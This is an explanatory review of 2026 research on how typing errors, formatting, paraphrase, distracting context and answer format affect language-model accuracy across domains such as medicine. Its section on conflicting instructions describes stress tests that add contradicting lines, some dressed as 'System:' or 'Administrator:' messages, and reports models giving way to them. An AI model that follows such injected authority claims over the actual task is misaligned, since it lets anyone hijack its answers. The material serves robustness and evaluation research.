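Larger models tend to be more robust, but not consistently. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of small models that make quick decisions, found that severe typing errors changed 16.0% of one 0.8-billion-parameter model's answers and 8.0% of the answers from a 4-billion-parameter model in the same family. Llama 3.3-70B, far larger than the other open-weight models Zhu tested, lost only one point in arithmetic to neighbouring-key errors but 13 to swapped letters.

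In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) found no clear link between size and robustness to typing errors among 12 open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters. They put errors into 10%, 30% and 50% of the words in each question, so that a question might begin "Which ov thr following fallacies happens". Phi-3.5-mini lost as much as 10.6% on MMLU, while the even smaller Gemma-2-2B scored above its baseline on a harder version of the same test. The errors had no consistent effect on GPQA scores. They attribute the weakness of the Phi models to training on synthetic and filtered text, which contains few typing errors, but they did not test this explanation.

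Baseline accuracy is also a poor predictor of robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on identifying what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B had the highest score on clean requests, but typing errors lowered its score almost nine times as much as they lowered the score of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B.

The explanation with the most evidence concerns the tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens (common words and pieces of words from a fixed list) before the model processes it. A familiar word like "problem" is usually a single token, while "porblem" breaks into several pieces that seldom occur together. Zhu and colleagues found that the amount of this splitting was the best predictor of which correct answers would turn wrong, even after they allowed for the extra length. In arithmetic problems, they also restored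 both the original tokens and the original attention pattern (how much weight the model gives each token) inside the models, which recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four models. Restoring only one of the two did not work reliably.

Other results suggest that splitting explains only part of the harm. Scanner-style misreadings split words even more than swapped letters do, yet they did little harm to Llama 3.3-70B. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the pieces are more familiar. In their most direct test, scores with typing errors and with padding of the same length differed by only two points on 500 questions, and swapped letters did less harm than the padding. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, changed how text was split without changing any letters. They found that models become partly tolerant of unusual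 splits during training, although training uses only one way of splitting each text.

The harm also depends on where the error is. When Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in the sentences needed to solve a problem, accuracy fell by 21 points. The same errors in an irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, which is within the range of chance. Running a spell-checker first improved results in only two of four conditions and worsened them in the other two. When Llama 3.1-8B rewrote the prompts itself to correct the spelling, its accuracy on reading questions fell from 73% to 13%, because it also altered the passages the questions were about.

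### Formatting and padding

A change of format alters the spacing, layout or punctuation but not the words, so the answer should not change. Mild changes usually do no harm. In the study of user requests, lower-case text made no measurable difference to the 28 more accurate models, and missing punctuation made almost none. No model in Golsefid's study collapsed under changed formatting at any level.

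Padding a prompt with quotation marks does more damage than padding it with spaces, and nobody has yet tested why. In Brittlebench, some open-weight models did even worse with quotation marks when the prompt also contained a few worked examples. Qwen3-8B then lost 27.3 points, and Llama 3.1-8B fell from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing would score about 20% to 25% on questions with four or five options, so Llama's score suggests that many of its replies contained no answer that the scoring program could read. If so, part of the loss comes from replies in the wrong format, and better answer extraction might recover some of it. Romanou and colleagues do not report how many replies were unreadable.

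The effect also depends on the task and the model. On a set of school arithmetic problems, padding cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5%, but Llama 3.3-70B lost only 4.5 points. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the broken spacing into their programs, which then could not run. HumanEval prompts contain the first lines of a program, where broken spacing is an error, so it is debatable whether this stressor preserves meaning.

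Kodavali and Singh changed the answer options instead. Replacing a wrong option with "None of these" slightly helped most models on three of their four multiple-choice tests, perhaps because it removed a tempting alternative. Replacing the correct option with "None of these" caused the largest losses of any change to the options on the same three tests. This change does not preserve the question's meaning, because "None of these" becomes the right answer. A model that picks the least bad of the other options will answer wrongly, even if it would have recognised the original answer.

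### Machine-written paraphrases

A paraphrase changes the words or sentence structure but keeps the facts and the question, so the answer should stay the same. Most models in Brittlebench lost about a point or less, and the two Llama 3.1 models improved by 2 to 3 points. The four models Golsefid tested also stayed above their collapse thresholds at every level of rewording.

Romanou and colleagues give two possible explanations for their result. Models may simply handle rewording well, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by replacing odd or clumsy phrasing with standard language or the kind of text that models do better on. The second explanation would account for why some scores went up, and it would make the test weak evidence of how well models handle people's own phrasing. Three experts gave 98% of their ratings to the top two grades for paraphrase quality, but this doesn't rule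 out the second explanation, because a faithful paraphrase can still be tidier than the original.

GPT-5 doesn't fit either reading well, since the same paraphrases lowered its scores by 4.6 to 5.7 points. Its minimal reasoning setting may have contributed, but Romanou and colleagues did not test it with more reasoning.

Machine-written paraphrases can still cause errors. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a model built to write paraphrases that expose factual errors. These paraphrases change the answers of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, even though the meaning stays the same. The harmful paraphrases were similar to the harmless ones in length and grammatical complexity, so those features do not explain the failures. The result probably reflects the search for damaging wordings, and it provides little evidence of how often ordinary paraphrases cause errors.

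To settle the dispute, researchers would need to test the same models on human and machine paraphrases of the same questions. Neither Brittlebench nor Golsefid's study makes this comparison. Romanou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sun, Shaib and Wallace in which instructions reworded by people consistently lowered scores. That gives some support to the tidying explanation, but the study used older models and changed the instructions rather than the questions. Until someone makes the comparison, testers whose users write their own questions should not treat machine-written paraphrases as a substitute for those questions.

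### Irrelevant and lengthy context

In this kind of test, the tester adds irrelevant sentences that the model should ignore. Golsefid tested plausible distractions separately from added length. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the first level of distraction and at the third level of added length, while the other three models did not collapse under either. One of those three, Phi-4-mini, was the least accurate of the four on clean problems, so general ability does not explain the difference.

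This result is better than older studies suggest. In *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study that started from the same 100 problems, adding a single clause that seemed relevant cut some models' accuracy by up to 65%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Golsefid's models are mostly newer and the added sentences had to pass a check for irrelevance. Prompt length alone does not seem to cause the errors, at least in short prompts, since the filler words in Zhu's study were harmless. A reasonable guess is that models fail because they treat the extra sentence as relevant, but these experiments did not test that.

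Text about the reader or the stakes can also lower a model's score. In Brittlebench, adding a persona to the prompt lowered Llama 3.1-8B's score by 14.8 points, but it lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and the three Qwen models by one point or less.

### Conflicting instructions

Golsefid's conflict tests leave the arithmetic problem intact but add an instruction that contradicts it. The model should still solve the original problem. At level 1 the instruction is a gentle suggestion, and at level 2 it hints at the wrong operation, such as adding where the problem calls for multiplying. Level 3 tells the model to ignore something. Levels 4 and 5 use authoritative language, with lines that begin "System:" or "Administrator:".

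All four models collapsed on this scale: GPT-4o-mini at level 2, Phi-4-mini at level 4, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash only at level 5. The top two levels resemble deliberate attacks more than anything an ordinary user would write. GPT-4o-mini's failure at level 2 is the most relevant to everyday use, because people often suggest a wrong method in good faith.

The right response at level 3 is also debatable. If a user writes a problem and then tells the model to disregard part of it, obeying may be the helpful response, but Golsefid's scoring counts only the original answer as correct.

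Models may give way because they rank instructions badly. Developers try to train them to prioritize instructions from a trusted source, such as the company running the service, over those from anyone else. A model that ranked instructions by their actual source would ignore a line in the user's message that begins with "System:". Golsefid's results are consistent with models judging authority by wording, but the study did not test why they gave way. Authority cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o-mini had already collapsed at a level with no claim to authority.

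Kodavali and Singh tested a gentler change, in which a new instruction replaces the old one with no conflict between them, such as asking for four different responses instead of two. This is a directional test because the output should change to match the new instruction. Performance fell by 2.85% on average, and models with extra training in following instructions held up better than those without it.

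### Questions that cannot be answered

Golsefid's seventh family of stresses makes questions unanswerable. A good reply says what is wrong with the question or asks for the missing fact. The scores below give full credit to such a reply and partial credit to one that only expresses doubt.

| Why the problem has no answer | Average score across the four models |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92% to 95% |
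| It relies on fabricated evidence | 78% to 90% |
| It depends on a value nobody can know yet | 36% to 74% |
| It involves something that does not exist | 33% to 67% |
| Its premise is impossible | 7% to 8% for three models, 47% for Phi-4-mini |

In a problem with an impossible premise, the question might be how many apples are left in a basket of 12 after Ana takes out 20. Golsefid found that the models usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. The strongest model, o4-mini, did no better than GPT-4o-mini, and the weakest model did best.

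The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the models to give a final numerical answer. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same prompt did not stop them from objecting when information was missing. The scores are also uncertain, because GPT-4o-mini graded all the replies, including its own, and Golsefid did not check its grades against human ones. The difference between 7% and 95% is too large for grading errors to explain easily, but the results in the middle rows of the table are less certain.

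The high scores for missing information may not carry over to conversation either. A missing number is easy to notice in an arithmetic problem, but the gaps were harder to spot in the health conversations that Afrasyab shortened, and many of the replies were too confident.

False premises also mislead more recent models, and people. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers that it and 17 other models gave in Humanity's First Exam. In 8% of these answers, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose details had changed. When the researchers tried out questions on humans, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

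### Several stressors at once

Real messages often have more than one fault, such as bad spelling in a long and badly formatted email. Romanou and colleagues tested pairs of stressors on one model, Qwen3-8B, and one test, MMLU. Some pairs cut accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either stressor did alone. The order of the stressors affected the result, and the second rarely offset the harm from the first.

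One model's result on one test cannot show how common such large losses are, but it does show that a model that withstands each stressor alone may not withstand them combined. The effect of increasing a stressor's strength is also unpredictable for some stressors. When Romanou and colleagues increased the amount of padding, extra spaces and line breaks had irregular and mostly small effects on Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, while quotation marks caused sharper drops at higher doses.

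### Written reasoning and newer models

Romanou and colleagues found that reasoning in writing before answering did little to protect Claude Opus 4.5 from typing errors, missing words and extra spaces in the prompt. Reasoning raised accuracy in general, but it reduced the drop caused by these stressors only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Both drops are smaller than those in the Brittlebench table, probably because this analysis pooled all the questions and left out any whose answer a program could not extract. The stressors also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as judged by GPT-5, which may be why reasoning helped so little.

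Zhu and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-5.4. Neighbouring-key errors lowered its score by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 points with reasoning set to high. They suggest that longer reasoning spreads an early misreading through more steps, but this is conjecture. Their comparison also used only 100 questions for each of four tasks, and some of the questions had altered numbers. The Claude result is based on tens of thousands of questions, so a small benefit from reasoning is better supported, though it may not hold for every model.

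Newer models have superseded all those tested in Brittlebench and Golsefid's study, and nobody appears to have published results from rerunning either on the leading models of late 2026. The closest substitute is Humanity's First Exam, which includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Its variants rename things, reorder clauses or alter pictures, so it does not measure how much a typing error or a stray quotation mark harms these models' performance.

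Language models can fail on close variants of questions they answer correctly. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family of four related questions, in 61% to 85% of cases it failed on only one question and got the other three right on all six tries. Many models often failed on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. This suggests that something in that variant was difficult, not that the models made random mistakes.

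More reasoning made most of these newer models more consistent. Moving from low to high effort raised the share of families that Gemini 4 Carbon answered correctly every time from 63.1% to 80.5%, and a similar change raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's share from 35.3% to 67.6%. Nearly all of Gemini 4 Carbon's improvement was on text and symbols. Its score rose by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, compared with 3.1 points on visual tasks. Gemini 4 Neon did no better overall at its highest effort than at low effort.

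## Why the same stress has different effects in different domains

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *FLUKE*, applied the same small edits to six tasks. Putting a sentence into the passive voice changed large language models' answers from right to wrong, or the reverse, on about 20% of questions about what a pronoun refers to, but on fewer than 3% of school arithmetic problems.

At least six causes could make the same stressor lower scores more in one domain than in another, and several usually act at once. The best supported is damage to information that the rest of the text does not repeat. Answer format clearly affects scores on the same questions, but there is much less evidence on how it affects the loss from a stressor such as typing errors. Simple arithmetic can show how baseline accuracy and mistakes in the test itself distort comparisons. Some published tests accidentally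 change the meaning of the text, though it is unclear how much of the loss this explains. The evidence is weakest for training coverage, the idea that models cope better with the kinds of text they saw most often in training.

### FLUKE's six tasks

The six tasks are finding names in a text, working out what a pronoun refers to, judging whether a text is positive or negative, spotting contradictions in a dialogue, solving school arithmetic problems and following detailed writing instructions. GPT-4o made about 100 edits of each kind for each task. For the first four tasks, paid annotators rejected faulty edits and answered the edited questions without seeing the original answers, so that the researchers could update the answer key where an edit had changed the correct answer. The researchers checked the last two tasks themselves.

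FLUKE counts every question on which a model's result changes, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The table shows the percentage of such questions for four of the tasks, averaged over GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1-405B, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Answers in the name-finding task can earn partial credit, so that column gives the average size of the change instead.

| Change | Finding names | Pronouns | Arithmetic | Following instructions |
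|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | 7.4 | 19.6 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Negation | 8.5 | 24.3 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Names and objects from other regions | 25.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Capital letters | 11.6 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Spelling | 6.4 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |

English marks names with capital letters, so changing the capitals removes a clue that helps in finding names but hardly matters for arithmetic. The passive voice reverses the order of the people in a sentence, which matters when the question is who "he" refers to. Most of the changes behind the 25% figure for names from other regions were improvements. Each model's figure is based on about 100 questions, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

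The spelling row seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who found that spelling errors did more harm in arithmetic problems from the same collection than in any other task. However, the two studies applied very different amounts of stress. Zhu and colleagues put errors into a tenth of the words and allowed them to fall on numbers, while FLUKE's researchers kept edits as small as possible and removed any that made a problem unsolvable. Zhu and colleagues also mostly tested much smaller models.

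### 23 models on MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared three less similar tests in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They used Llama 3.3-70B to replace words with synonyms in one version of each test and rearrange sentences in another, then ran 23 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on every version.

| Test | What the model does | Questions | Average loss from synonyms | Average loss from rearranged sentences |
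|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Picks one of four options on an academic subject | 15,858 | 7.72 points of accuracy | 1.64 |
| SQuAD | Finds the answer in a Wikipedia passage | 1,000 | 3.38 points of overlap with the correct answer | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | Writes free-text answers about 20 clinical cases | 135 | 1.25 points out of 50 | 0.54 |

The effect of synonyms varies a great deal between the three tests, but the results don't show that clinical language contributes to the difference. The clinical test appears to be the most robust, since 1.25 out of 50 is only 2.5% of the scale. However, the tests differ in subject, answer format and scoring, and Llama reworded different parts of each one. On MMLU, it reworded the answer options as well as the question. On SQuAD, the researchers told it not to change the answer in the passage.

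Rankings of the 23 models were also more stable on MMLU than on AMEGA. With synonyms, the rank correlation was 0.98 on MMLU and 0.89 on AMEGA. Kostić and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the clinical task. But AMEGA has 135 questions and MMLU has 15,858, so chance would also make AMEGA's rankings less stable.

### RoMA and differences within one task

Robustness can vary even between categories of a single task. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, studied this with a method called RoMA, which estimates how likely a random small change is to alter a model's answer. It works in four steps:

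1. Make up to 1,000 versions of a sentence by replacing words with close neighbours in Word2Vec, an older system that places words near each other if they occur in similar contexts.
2. Record the model's confidence in the runner-up answer for each version.
3. Check whether these confidence values follow a bell curve, and rescale them if they do not.
4. Use the curve to estimate the share of versions on which the runner-up would win.

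On small networks where an exact count was possible, RoMA's estimates were within about one percentage point of that count. RoMA samples changes at random instead of searching for a harmful one, so it is closer to a test of ordinary stress, although Levy and colleagues call the property it measures "adversarial robustness".

The researchers applied the method to two saved versions of BERT, an older model, as they classified 1,821 sentences as positive or negative. The versions kept the right answer on 97.2% and 96.6% of the altered inputs. The bell curve did not fit typing errors, so the researchers tried every possible replacement of a single letter, and the versions kept the right answer on 94.6% and 93.8%. One version was more robust on negative sentences and the other on positive ones, so the language of positive or negative reviews cannot be the whole explanation. This is modest evidence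 about modern systems, but it is a reason to report results by category, because an average over both would hide the difference.

### Information that the text does not repeat

A reader can often work out a damaged word from the words around it. If a typing error spoils "daily" in "take one tablet daily, so that 30 tablets last 30 days", the rest of the sentence still gives the schedule. But nothing else in the sentence reveals the mistake when "take 5 mg" becomes "take 8 mg". Losing the "no" in "no history of diabetes" likewise reverses the meaning without leaving any sign of an error. The same rate of errors should therefore do more harm in domains where a single number or short word determines the answer.

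A tester can isolate this cause by putting the same kind of error into a sentence the answer depends on and then into an irrelevant one. When Zhu and colleagues did this with arithmetic problems, only the errors in the needed sentences did clear harm. Nothing else about the problems differed, which makes this the cleanest experiment on any of the six causes. In a separate analysis, they found that whether an error had hit a number predicted which correct answers would turn wrong, while the amount of damaged text and the model's attention to the damaged words did not.

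Their comparison between tasks also fits this explanation, but is weaker evidence for it. Swapping letters in a tenth of the words lowered four open-weight models' scores by an average of 24 points in arithmetic and 7 points on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Passages tend to repeat information, which could explain the smaller drop, but so could a model's ability to guess yes-or-no answers.

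Writing systems differ in how much information is lost when one character is wrong. An English word with one wrong letter keeps most of its spelling, but a wrong Chinese character can remove a whole word. When Zhu and colleagues replaced characters in Chinese arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3-70B's score fell from 94% to 64%, although neighbouring-key errors in English had lowered its score by only one point. Each result comes from only 100 problems, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

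Deleting words destroys more information than misspelling them. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested both on five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and deletion reduced performance more. Finding facts in a passage was the most fragile of their three tasks, even though they left the answer intact. In the other two tasks, they also left the answer options intact, so a model could still use them. Synonyms had the opposite pattern in the study by Kostić and colleagues, where performance fell more on multiple-choice questions than on passage questions. A synonym usually leaves enough information to find the answer in a passage, and on MMLU, synonyms also replaced words in the answer options.

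### Language the model saw in training

A model trained on many clinical notes will probably interpret "pt c/o SOB" as a patient complaining of shortness of breath. It could also handle common misspellings better than random ones, since a common misspelling may appear thousands of times in the training text and a random one may not appear at all.

The ideal test would train two copies of a model on equal amounts of text, with the domain's documents and their natural errors included for only one copy, and then stress both. That is expensive for a large model, and outsiders seldom know what a commercial model has read. The available evidence is indirect:

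- *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings* (2021) found that older systems trained on general text were more fragile on biomedical text than their biomedical counterparts. The general systems also started with lower scores, and all of these systems are far simpler than current models.
- Scanner-style misreadings did little harm in Zhu's study, perhaps because they break words into familiar pieces.
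- Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed 12 models only the answer options of medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the question. The models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. When the researchers hid the options, the advantage grew to 14.5 points.

The last result suggests that models rely less on help from the options when a question is familiar. But distinctive options make a question easier both to guess and to answer, so memory may not be the reason. Nananukul and Kejriwal treat reconstruction only as a proxy.

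Another of their results counts against a simple version of this explanation. The two models with extra medical training, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, lost the most points when the answer options were removed (40.0 and 37.6). Extra training in a domain's language evidently does not protect a model against every change within that domain. If unfamiliar vocabulary were a major problem in medicine, swapping technical terms for everyday ones should also have made more difference than the 1.4 points Zhao and Yang measured, although the everyday words may well be more familiar.

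### Answer format

A model that has misread part of a multiple-choice question may still recognise the most likely answer among the options, which is not possible when it has to write the answer from memory. But multiple choice also gives a tester more to change, including the text of the options and their labels and order, which should not matter. In extraction tasks, scoring based on exact wording can mark down a correct answer that includes one extra word.

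Removing the answer options greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. The 12 models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested averaged 82.3% on 2,576 medical exam questions with the options and 50.9% without them. Part of that drop probably comes from questions that make little sense without options, such as any that ask "which of the following" is true. The 	size of the drop also depends on the questions. In *ROUNDS* (2026), a study of seven models making diagnoses, Qwen3-4B lost 54.0 points on one set of skin cases when the options were removed, but only 16.6 on questions from a US medical licensing exam.

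Multiple-choice options can also mislead systems. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on the same six difficult patient cases in free-text and multiple-choice formats. In 16 of 42 comparisons, the system passed in only one format, ten times in free text and six times in multiple choice. Several of the wrong options were mistakes that systems had made in free text, which may have made those options especially likely to be chosen. Each system answered only once, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences.

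None of these experiments measures how format changes the harm from a stressor. That would take four runs on the same questions, one for each combination of answer options (present or absent) and typing errors (present or absent). If the errors lower the score by 5 points with options and by 12 without, format accounts for 7 points of the difference.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, instead kept the format fixed. Models from four families chose one labelled option for each question in six datasets, three with correct answers and three that ask for opinions or values. They measured consistency, the share of a question's variants that received its most common answer.

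| Change | Consistency on factual questions | Consistency on opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Spelling | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

The gaps remain when every question has the same format, so format cannot be the only cause. Still, reordering the options did far more damage than any other stressor, and it is possible only in multiple-choice questions. The gap between factual and opinion questions may come partly from the scales in opinion surveys, where "agree" and "strongly agree" are close together but count as different answers.

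### Baseline accuracy

A domain full of very hard questions can look robust if models are guessing. On a test with four options, random guesses are right 25% of the time with or without typing errors. Kodavali and Singh give a similar explanation for the lack of any clear pattern on GPQA, where they think the difficulty of the questions outweighs small changes to the text. By contrast, on a test that models have nearly mastered, wording can account for most of the variation, as Romanou and colleagues suggest for MMLU.

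The 23-model study shows how much this can matter. Kostić and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between a model's size and its loss from synonyms on MMLU, and concluded that larger models are less robust on that test. But the smallest models were close to guessing. Llama 3.2-1B started at 25.7% and lost 0.9 points, while GPT-OSS-120b started at 86.1% and lost 9.7. A fairer comparison looks only at the accuracy a model has beyond guessing:

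share lost = accuracy drop ÷ (baseline accuracy − 25)

For GPT-OSS-120b, this is 9.7 ÷ 61.1, or 16%, and Qwen3-235B is about the same. The six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that scored well above 25% lost 18% to 24%. By this measure, larger models are slightly more robust on MMLU, the reverse of the published conclusion. The formula assumes that a model picks at random when it does not know an answer, which is only roughly true. On the other two tests, where lucky guesses are much less likely, Kostić and colleagues found that larger models tended to lose less.

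Researchers can separate the effect of baseline accuracy from other causes by comparing equally difficult questions across domains. If medical and legal questions with the same baseline accuracy lose different amounts of accuracy under the same stress, baseline accuracy cannot explain the difference.

### Changes that alter the meaning

"Theft" and "robbery" are near-synonyms in everyday English but different offences in law. Replacing "teaspoon" with "spoon" makes a dose impossible to work out, even though the change sounds harmless. A tester who judges such substitutions by everyday English will let more faulty questions through in specialist domains, and models will then look more brittle in those domains than they are.

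Kostić and colleagues instructed Llama 3.3-70B to keep specialist terms, but in one of their published examples, it changed the correct option of a psychology question from "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of Abraham Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory could probably still work out the answer, but the question now tests something slightly different. Mistakes like this may account for part of the 7.72-point loss on MMLU. RoMA has a similar weakness, because Word2Vec may treat opposites such as "good" and "bad" as close neighbours when they often occur in the same contexts.

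To check for such errors, Golsefid had a language model confirm that each altered problem still implied the original, which seems adequate for school arithmetic but less so for a contract. Otmakhova and colleagues used human reviewers, who accepted 70% to 90% of the edits in most tests. A tenth or more of unchecked machine-written edits may therefore be faulty.

A tester could measure how much faulty changes to the questions contribute to the accuracy drop by having specialists answer the altered questions without seeing the originals. The tester would then calculate the drop twice, once with all the questions and once without those whose correct answer had changed or become unclear. If the drop shrank from 10 points to 6, the faulty changes would account for the other 4.

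### Errors in the answer key or the grader

Answer keys have more errors in some subjects than in others. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error, compared with 57% of the virology questions. About 30% of the virology questions have a wrong answer in the key, and others are unclear.

Wrong answer keys tend to hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and the key is wrong for a random 30% of the questions. On those questions, the model gets credit only when its mistake matches the key, which is about a third of the time if there are four options. Its measured accuracy therefore falls from about 64% to 58%, a drop of 6 points instead of 10.

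- Measured baseline: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × (10% ÷ 3) = 64%
- Measured accuracy under stress: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × (20% ÷ 3) = 58%

The measured loss is 6 points instead of 10. Another subject with the same true loss but an accurate answer key would look much less robust, though only the quality of the marking differs.

Free-text answers avoid some of these problems but need a grader, often another language model. According to *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), earlier studies found such graders biased and inconsistent. A grader that sometimes gives the same answer different marks will produce flips even when the model's answer has not changed. This could affect AMEGA, which used a language model as its grader. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, however, a human expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts by Claude Sonnet 5, which graded the free-text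 answers.

A tester can check the grader by submitting the same replies twice, and check the answer key by having specialists answer a sample of the questions. Either check can give a wrong result. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared two careful corrections of the same 100 mathematics questions and found that they differed on one question, where an expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

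### Splitting a gap between two domains

In a made-up example, typing errors lower a model's score by 4 points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and by 15 points on free-text medical questions. Some of the 11-point gap may come from differences in baseline accuracy and format, so it doesn't show that medical language is nearly four times as fragile. Two extra runs can measure how much of the gap those differences explain.

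| Questions | Format | Baseline accuracy | With typing errors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, all | Multiple choice | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| General knowledge, harder questions only | Multiple choice | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| Medicine | Multiple choice | 80% | 71% | 9 points |
| Medicine | Free text | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

Each row changes one thing from the row above, so the differences between the drops add up to the whole gap:

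- Baseline: 6 − 4 = 2 points
- Remaining domain effect: 9 − 6 = 3 points
- Format: 15 − 9 = 6 points

More than half of the gap comes from the format. Only 3 points are attributable to medicine itself, and they combine the effects of unrepeated information, unfamiliar language, altered meanings and faulty marking. Separating these effects would require the tests described above.

The 6 points attributed to format include some effect of difficulty, because removing the options also lowered the baseline from 80% to 60%. The split also depends on the order of the steps. If the tester had converted the general-knowledge questions to free text instead, format might have added only 3 points, and the domain effect would have been larger. The results in *ROUNDS* suggest that such differences can be big, since removing options lowered scores by very different amounts on two sets of medical questions.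 A better approach is to run both orders and report the range.

If the tester chooses the harder general-knowledge questions by taking those this model failed on a single run, the model will have missed some by chance and will get them right the next time, which makes the errors look less harmful than they are. Results from other models are a safer guide to difficulty.

A 3-point remainder is also hard to measure. Suppose each set has 500 questions, and the typing errors change the result on 15% of the medical questions and 12% of the harder general ones. The margin of error on the difference between the two drops is then about 4.5 points, so the true domain effect could easily be zero. With 2,000 questions in each set, the margin falls to about 2.2 points, which is just small enough to detect a 3-point difference.

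## What studies found in medicine, law, finance and customer service

Researchers have tested robustness more often in medicine than in law or finance, where there is little evidence. In most of the studies below, misspelled words did less harm than false claims, missing information or reworded instructions. The losses are hard to compare because the studies score different things. Nearly all the models tested are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

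### Damaged text in health tasks

Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical model. All three classified tweets by mood and abstracts of medical papers by type of disease. GPT and Llama also answered questions about medical notes. Joshi used three stressors: typing errors, words replaced by similar-sounding ones (such as "heel" for "heal"), and deleted words. Each stressor had three levels, and the highest level of deletion removed half of the words.

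Performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 cases, where "stable" means a loss of less than 5% of the original score. The 270 cases count each of 72 combinations of model, task, stressor and level three or four times, once per scoring formula. When Joshi counts each combination once, 40 of the 72 are stable or better, almost the same share, but the share that improved falls from 14% to 7%.

| Stressor | Improved | Stable | Lost 5% to 50% | Lost more than 50% |
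|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Similar-sounding words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Deleting words lowered performance the most, but deletion often changes a question's meaning, so some of the losses in the bottom row come from questions that no longer had a clear answer.

Some of the gains are doubtful too. The answer key classed an abstract about gallbladder cancer as a digestive disease. The model classed it as a tumour, which was marked wrong. When damage to the words "carcinoma" and "cancer" hid that the disease was a cancer, the model gave the expected answer. Gallbladder cancer belongs in both categories, so the second answer was no more correct than the first, even though it scored higher.

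GPT was the least steady of the three models. In the full count, it had 34 of the 38 improvements and 12 of the 15 losses of more than half.

### False claims and everyday wording

Zhao and Yang reported in July 2026 that models lost an average of 7.2 points from false claims and 1.4 from everyday wording, but the losses differed greatly between models and tasks. Each model answered 100 research questions with a passage to read and 100 medical exam questions, and classified 100 tweets by their attitude to Covid-19 vaccines. The table gives the points lost to false claims.

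| Model | Research questions | Exam questions | Vaccine tweets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 11 | 16 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | −2 | 19 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 9 | 4 | 11 | 8.0 |

Zhao and Yang suggest that performance dropped most on the tweets because they came without a passage or a list of clinical answers to guide the model. Another explanation is that the false claims were more relevant to the tweets. Many of the claims came from collections of Covid-19 misinformation, so a vaccine tweet could be paired with a claim about natural immunity, while a question about lung cancer was paired with one about intensive care. An irrelevant claim is probably easier to ignore. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to pair all three kinds of question with equally relevant claims.

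On the lung cancer question, a false claim led three of the four models to change a correct "yes" to "maybe" rather than "no". The scoring counts both as errors, although a person who reads "maybe" may be more likely to check the answer.

The paper overstates the statistical certainty of its results. Only Mistral-7B's range of uncertainty with false claims lies wholly below its range without them, but the text says this is true of every model. The other models' ranges overlap, though the effect on them could still be real, because each model answered the same questions both times. Still, Llama's average loss is about seven questions out of 300, which could easily be chance.

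### Emergency cases on local models

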